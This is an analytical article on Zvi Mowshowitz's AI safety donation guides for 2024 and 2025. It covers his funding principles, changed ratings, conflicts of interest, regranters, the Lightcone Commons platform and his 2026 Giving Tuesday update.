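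Mowshowitz thought the best places to give were those a donor knows about personally. Other funders can already see the obvious opportunities and probably fund the best of them, so those that remain are worse than average. For example, suppose 20 of 100 well-known charities are excellent. If funders fully fund 15 of those and 20 of the others, only 5 of the 65 that still need money are excellent, which lowers the proportion from 20% to under 8%.

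A donor can escape this problem by knowing why others haven't given. The simplest reason is that they haven't heard of the project, and Mowshowitz called giving in that case "a great trade." Lightcone Infrastructure was already famous in its field, but a lawsuit from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made it very hard to raise money. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, wouldn't support it even though its own evaluators found Lightcone highly effective. Lightcone's lack of money was therefore weaker evidence than usual about its quality. But if every donor relies on personal knowledge and gives to people they know, outsiders do no better than they did in the SFF round.

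Mowshowitz also warned against asking only what the next dollar would do. For example, a charity might have a core project that needs $600,000 and does 10 units of good per dollar, and a side project that needs $400,000 and does 2. It has raised $600,000. If it pays for the core project first, the next dollar goes to the side project and does 2 units of good. If it pays for the side project first, the core project is $400,000 short and the next dollar does 10. A donor with another option worth 5 units per dollar would therefore fund the charity only if it had paid for the side project first, even though paying for the core project first does more than twice as much good with the same money.

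Mowshowitz's remedy was for donors to "use decision theory," meaning that they should consider what their way of giving encourages charities to do, as well as what a single gift achieves. A year later he was harsher, accusing donors of "defecting" if they give only when a key project is in danger and leave others to carry the cost. The advice is slightly at odds with the S-process, in which recommenders value each charity's next dollar. He objects only to using that kind of reasoning alone, and he used it himself when he said that further effort was better spent on things other than talent funnels.

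The same concern about incentives led Mowshowitz to support unconditional grants to individuals. He thought that applying for money and constantly justifying your existence was miserable, particularly for the creative and technical people who do much of the best work. At best it distracts them, and by default it pushes them toward projects that are easy to explain. He believed this was doing huge damage to academic science. His main example of unconditional funding was his own blog, whose anonymous donors give him their opinions but never try to influence his decisions. This is a single case described by the person who benefits from it, so it shows that such grants can work when donors choose well, but not how often they do.

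These views affected his ratings. He gave Emergent Ventures high confidence partly because Cowen decides quickly and applicants don't need to do paperwork or look legible. The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants mostly to individuals working on existential risk, got low confidence. According to the fund, an application should take one or two hours to write. Mowshowitz worried that this estimate left out the time spent forming a plan, and he didn't know how far the process favored insiders or steered people toward standard projects.

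Mowshowitz recommended combining unconditional grants with retrospective funding. In his view, people who have done exceptional work should get more freedom than the expected value of their next project would justify, and donors should presume that they have good reasons for choosing it. Donors should at least not make them prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. The danger is that donors will keep funding someone whose work has declined. Mowshowitz left donors free to disagree with a project, but donors who often do so will be back to evaluating each proposal.

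### Corrections and a dispute over Orthogonal

Readers on Substack argued most about Orthogonal, a group that works on agent foundations. Mowshowitz had funded it before and gave it high confidence, though he noted that his sources were less enthusiastic than they had been. One reader agreed with the recommendation, vouched for the people running the group, and hoped to work there someday. Another disagreed, having stopped following Orthogonal more than a year earlier after deciding that its members were confused about basic mathematics, including the meaning of expected value. A third, who had dealt with the group a little, replied that it had improved a lot and that its oddities were mostly private shorthand, which made its work hard for newcomers to follow.

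The first reader had a personal interest and the second had old information, so we can't tell from the exchange whether the rating was right. If the third reader was correct, the exchange does show that Mowshowitz had to depend on sources here because an outsider can't easily tell unfamiliar notation from confused thinking.

Other readers corrected facts. Mowshowitz had written that a grant would let the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy pursue a PhD, but one reader believed Yampolskiy was already a tenured professor. Another noted that Founders Pledge only recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which Mowshowitz had listed as being "at Founders Pledge." A third said he had referred to Cillian Crosson, who ran two of the listed fellowships, as a woman. Small errors like these are unsurprising in 74 entries written under time pressure, and two of the three concern the leader lines and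 names meant to help readers identify the organizations.

In the comments, one reader said that Encode Justice, a youth group, did care about existential risk, though Mowshowitz feared it might drift toward other AI issues. Another had been impressed by how Catalyze Impact, a low-rated group that helps start AI safety organizations, had built its team. A more skeptical reader questioned Mowshowitz's claim that Kokotajlo's stand had freed others at OpenAI to speak, asking whether anyone had revealed anything important in the six months since.

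Mowshowitz told the reader who couldn't find "The Scenario Project" that he had forgotten to include the email contacts, and he added them. When a reader joked that a writer shouldn't boast of feeling no pressure to be legible, he answered that he tried very hard to be legible, just not to his donors, except insofar as they were also readers.

One reader couldn't afford to give on this scale but found the post useful for learning which organizations people familiar from the blog worked for. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed donors to Mowshowitz's recommendations in a discussion of funding gaps in AI safety, and someone later cited the 2025 edition when suggesting an adviser for major donors.

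## The 2025 edition and the decision not to renew the list in 2026

For the second edition, in November 2025, Mowshowitz combined what he had learned in the 2024 and 2025 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and added some organizations that had applied to neither. The post was already very long, so he set a higher bar for inclusion, especially for organizations new to the list. The list still grew from 74 entries to 83. He also put it on a website where readers can search it or sort it by mission, funding needed or confidence.

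The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, up from $19.01 million a year earlier, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Mowshowitz was again one of the recommenders on the freedom track. The track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million, about $4.7 million each on average, although SFF had expected only $2 million to $4 million from the whole track. Even so, he found that many good applicants were outgrowing what the fund could support. He kept the same thresholds for Funding Needed, and the number of entries at the top level doubled.

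| Funding Needed | 2024 entries | 2025 entries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Low | 11 | 16 |
| Medium | 44 | 31 |
| High | 16 | 32 |
| Not given | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 83 |

The entry with no funding level belongs to the Effective Institutions Project (EIP). Mowshowitz listed EIP twice, once for its work on AI governance and once for advising donors.

### Changed verdicts

Mowshowitz lowered his confidence somewhat in organizations he had last investigated in 2024 and had heard nothing about since. This probably explains why the Talos Network, which places fellows in policy organizations, dropped from medium to low without any new criticism in its entry. Transluce rose from low to medium because it had grown to 14 people and now had a track record.

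The confidence label for Existential Risk Observatory is wrong. The group is mostly the work of Otto Barten, who used to get existential risk into the news for modest amounts of money and now researches how a pause in AI development could work. Mowshowitz wrote that Barten's track record was less relevant to the new work and that he had "bumped them down to low confidence." But he left the label at medium, so anyone who sorts by it will rank the group higher than he does.

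Safer AI lost its high rating because Simeon Campos decided to leave and start a company. He made that decision after the SFF round, in which the freedom track had recommended $307,000 of Safer AI's $311,000. If the other recommenders on the track trusted Campos as much as Mowshowitz did, they lost much of their reason for the grant when he left.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy went from medium to high because Mowshowitz had seen more of its work. Its leader, Peter Wildeford, had been publishing analysis on Substack and Twitter that Mowshowitz found useful. The institute also had solid connections with Republicans, which few groups in the field have. Wildeford's writing is the kind of evidence Mowshowitz likes best, because he can check it himself. But it is better evidence of Wildeford's understanding of the subject than of the institute's impact on policy, which Mowshowitz had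 been unsure about in 2024.

Mowshowitz lowered the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, from medium to low, even though his sources still thought it did good work. He worried that its policy requests were too moderate and that it was too big, and he doubted how much Britain, which had changed governments, could affect events elsewhere. These are mostly disagreements about strategy, and other evaluators evidently weighed them differently. The main track recommended $527,000 for the centre, and the freedom track recommended $38,000.

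The freedom track's totals only roughly reflect Mowshowitz's own views. For example, the track recommended just over $1 million for Principles of Intelligence, a fellowship program he rates low.

METR kept its high confidence rating, but its listed funding need rose from none to the highest level because it had to start raising money again. A donor who relied on the 2024 funding label in late 2025 would have passed over an organization that Mowshowitz now thought could confidently absorb "quite a bit of capital."

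Most of METR's $548,000 from SFF came as a matching pledge, which was new in 2025. Jaan Tallinn promises to add a set amount, such as $0.50, $1 or $3, for each dollar other people donate, up to a limit. With a $1 match, a $10,000 donation brings the charity $20,000. About $9.7 million of the round's recommendations were matching pledges.

Applicants who accepted pledges instead of ordinary grants got a boost in the S-process, because the software counted the outside money they would need to attract. Mowshowitz tried to adjust his valuations for this and ended up giving EIP less than he later wished. Of EIP's $378,000, $358,000 was a matching pledge.

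### A softer view of talent funnels

Mowshowitz was less skeptical of talent funnels than in 2024, mainly because he expected more funding. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be able to sell shares, and some would have donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later. In the earlier example of 70 capable people and 50 jobs, doubled funding could support 100 jobs, and 30 would stay empty unless someone had trained more people in advance.

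But the same AI companies might hire every strong safety researcher they can find, and some trainees could make AI more capable instead of safer. Mowshowitz still guessed that training would get too large a share of attention and money. He advised donors who wanted to fund it anyway to choose programs that take care not to become recruiting channels for the companies.

His ratings hardly reflect the softer view. He gave low confidence to 10 of the 19 talent funnels in 2025, about the same proportion as the 8 of 15 in 2024. Five got high confidence, and he has close personal ties to two of those, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and its spin-off, the Bramble Center.

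### Conflicts of interest

The list opens with two entries for Mowshowitz's own work, Balsa Research and his blog, under the heading "Organizations that Are Literally Me." He told readers that the blog was fine without their money and that they should feel no pressure to give. His top pick across all categories is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the conference venue Lighthaven. He has ties to LessWrong and its staff, and he sits on the board of CFAR, formerly Lightcone's umbrella organization. Lightcone needed roughly $3 million a year, and he thought it could make excellent use of more than ten times that amount.

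The Good Ancestor Foundation, which prepares for disasters such as nuclear war and solar flares, helps handle the funding for Mowshowitz's blog. He disclosed this, but also offered it, perhaps half jokingly, as a sign that the foundation makes good decisions. A reader should still ignore this evidence, because he would have the same reason to be grateful if the foundation's other work were poor.

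He gave high confidence to all six of these entries: Balsa, the blog, Lightcone, Good Ancestor, CFAR and Bramble. He gave it to 32 of the other 77, or about 42%. The difference could be favoritism, but we'd also expect it if he were perfectly fair, because people tend to work with organizations they already believe in. He said he was on CFAR's board because he thought it was a worthwhile use of his time. He also knows these organizations far better than most of the others, and the rating is supposed to measure how sure he is.

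Disclosure lets readers discount his opinion, but they still don't know by how much, and they don't get a second opinion from someone without the conflict. SFF's recusal rule does a little better because it leaves the decision to other recommenders. They were enthusiastic about Lightcone in 2025, when the main track recommended $1,245,000 of Lightcone's $1,311,000.

That support came from people other than Mowshowitz, though not from people outside his circle. The main track's named recommenders included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which has long been close to LessWrong. CFAR, Bramble and Good Ancestor lack even this check, since none of them appears among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations for the round, though they may not have applied.

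### Giving through someone else

Mowshowitz encouraged donors, particularly employees of AI companies, to compare notes with people they trust instead of doing all the research alone. He was much less comfortable with donors letting large institutions, including those of effective altruism, decide for them. He thought money given directly to large foundations would often be "captured," meaning it would end up serving other people's aims.

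He nevertheless saw good reasons to use a regranter. Regranters can make small, well-targeted grants, save donors time, and shield them from pitches. Suppose it takes 20 hours to investigate a charity properly. A donor who values an hour at $50 would use $1,000 worth of time to make a $2,000 donation. A fund that pools $2 million from a thousand such donors can do the same work once, for 0.05% of the money. With a saving that large, the fund is worth using even if its managers have no better judgment than its donors, as long as their goals are roughly the same.

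As a recommender, Mowshowitz had already done the research and could fund good organizations directly, so he gave regranters nothing. His ratings for outside donors were mixed:

- **SFF:** high confidence, and his first choice for a large sum. He thought more money would motivate recommenders to spend more time on their decisions. But SFF doesn't take donations, and a funder has to put at least $250,000 into a round.
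- **AI Risk Mitigation Fund:** high confidence, partly because other recommenders respected its leader's ability to judge projects.
- **Manifund:** medium confidence. It gives budgets to individual regranters, including Mowshowitz.
- **Long Term Future Fund:** low confidence, as in 2024. He wondered whether the last grants it could afford were much worse than its average ones.
- **Longview Philanthropy:** low confidence. It advises people who give more than $1 million a year and runs funds that others can donate to. He would find its analysis useful, but worried that it would be drawn to the obvious, legible choices.

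Leaving the decision to an individual also has problems. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* lists Mowshowitz among the Manifund regranters who understand the technical problems exceptionally well, but adds that these regranters don't seem to make many grants. Mowshowitz himself had said that he was willing to regrant other people's money, but had so little time that he would mostly rely on what he already knew.

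### The trouble with "Funding Needed: Low"

The most useful criticism of the 2025 edition came from a Substack reader who liked the post but thought the term "Funding Needed" was misleading. Someone skimming it would take "Low" to mean that an organization doesn't need the money, when it can equally mean that the organization is tiny and about to close.

For example, a charity with a yearly budget of $100,000 and $20,000 in the bank would run out of money in less than two and a half months without donations. It would need $80,000 more to get through the year, so its label would be "Low." A charity with a yearly budget of $10 million, two years of reserves and a plausible plan to spend another $3 million would be labeled "High." A $20,000 donation would pay for ten weeks of the small charity's work but less than a day of the large one's.

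The objection seems right to me about the wording, which would be easy to fix. "Room for more funding" describes the same thing without implying urgency.

Adding a separate rating for urgency would be harder to justify on Mowshowitz's own principles. It would help donors find charities that had let key projects run short of money, and he doesn't want donors to reward that. He also told readers not to worry much about modestly overfunding an organization, since relief from fundraising is valuable in itself. That advice helps small charities only if readers haven't already filtered them out.

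### New money and Lightcone Commons

By mid-2026 the expected money looked much closer. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicted that a lot of it would come from people selling shares when Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market. A listing matters because employees can hold valuable shares for years without having cash to give away.

The blogger Arnold Kling (2026), in *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, quotes Nan Ransohoff's estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give about $37 billion more per year, roughly a thousand times what SFF recommended in 2025. Ransohoff calls the figure "directional napkin math," and only some of the money would go to AI safety. Kling was unhappy that the people who direct charitable spending might have so much power, and would prefer that the rich invest in businesses.

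Mowshowitz also expected things to go badly by default. He thought busy, inexperienced donors would choose safe and legible charities, hand their money to bureaucratic regranters that all make the same mistakes, or put off giving for years. He encouraged them to try Lightcone Commons instead, a new platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure. It used a version of the S-process and was open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year.

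Funders on the platform can follow evaluators, choose charities themselves, or do both. When several want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving in the round. If one is giving $3 million and another $1 million, they pay $300,000 and $100,000 of a $400,000 grant. According to Lightcone Commons, evaluators can also recommend organizations that never applied, which might help projects whose founders are bad at fundraising or don't know where to ask.

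The platform also addresses a problem Mowshowitz had just encountered in his fourth SFF round. The 2026 recommenders faced more than 200 applications even after the initial filter, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down." He agreed with the specific complaints another recommender had published but still viewed SFF positively overall. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons can ignore applications outside their areas, as he planned to do. This should improve the judgments they make, but an unusual project could fall outside everyone's area.

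Mowshowitz had a new conflict of interest because he was to be one of the first round's evaluators. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and Lightcone, his top-rated charity, takes another 3%. If funders put $2 million through his recommendations, he would earn $40,000 and Lightcone $60,000, unless the funders qualified for the large-funder discount described in the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. The fee pays for evaluators' time, which SFF's recommenders never seem to have enough of. It also rewards evaluators for attracting funders, which is somewhat different from rewarding them for choosing well.

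One reader asked why Lightcone, which always seemed close to bankruptcy, should coordinate other people's fundraising. Its trouble raising money may have had more to do with its reputation and the FTX lawsuit than with its judgment of charities, but funders do need the platform to stay in operation. Another reader wondered whether applicants should imitate projects that had won grants before, or if that would count as gaming the system. Mowshowitz had faced the same difficulty since he published his advice to applicants in 2021.

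### Giving Tuesday 2026

In mid-2026, Mowshowitz still planned to publish a third edition soon. On December 1, he told readers in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had not had time to renew the list that season. He instead offered a fundraising letter from Balsa, followed by an update on his top picks and his view of the landscape, with a focus on Lightcone Commons.

In the letter, his colleague Jennifer Chen asks for $650,000. Balsa usually raises about $100,000 a year, but it received $280,000 in 2025 and used it to hire a maritime policy analyst in Washington. Chen argues that the next few months are unusually important for the Jones Act. In March 2026, after the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the government suspended the law's restrictions for petroleum products. Balsa tracked the ships and found that the American fleet stayed in full use even as dozens of foreign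 tankers joined the trade. This is evidence against the fear that foreign competition would put American ships out of work, at least while fuel markets are so disrupted.

Chen also quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Matthews estimates that the funder's usual standard for global health and wellbeing grants would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early. At that rate, Balsa's $650,000 would be worthwhile if it raised the chance by about 0.4 percentage points. The calculation gives outside support to Mowshowitz's choice of cause, but it doesn't show whether Balsa can change the odds by that much.
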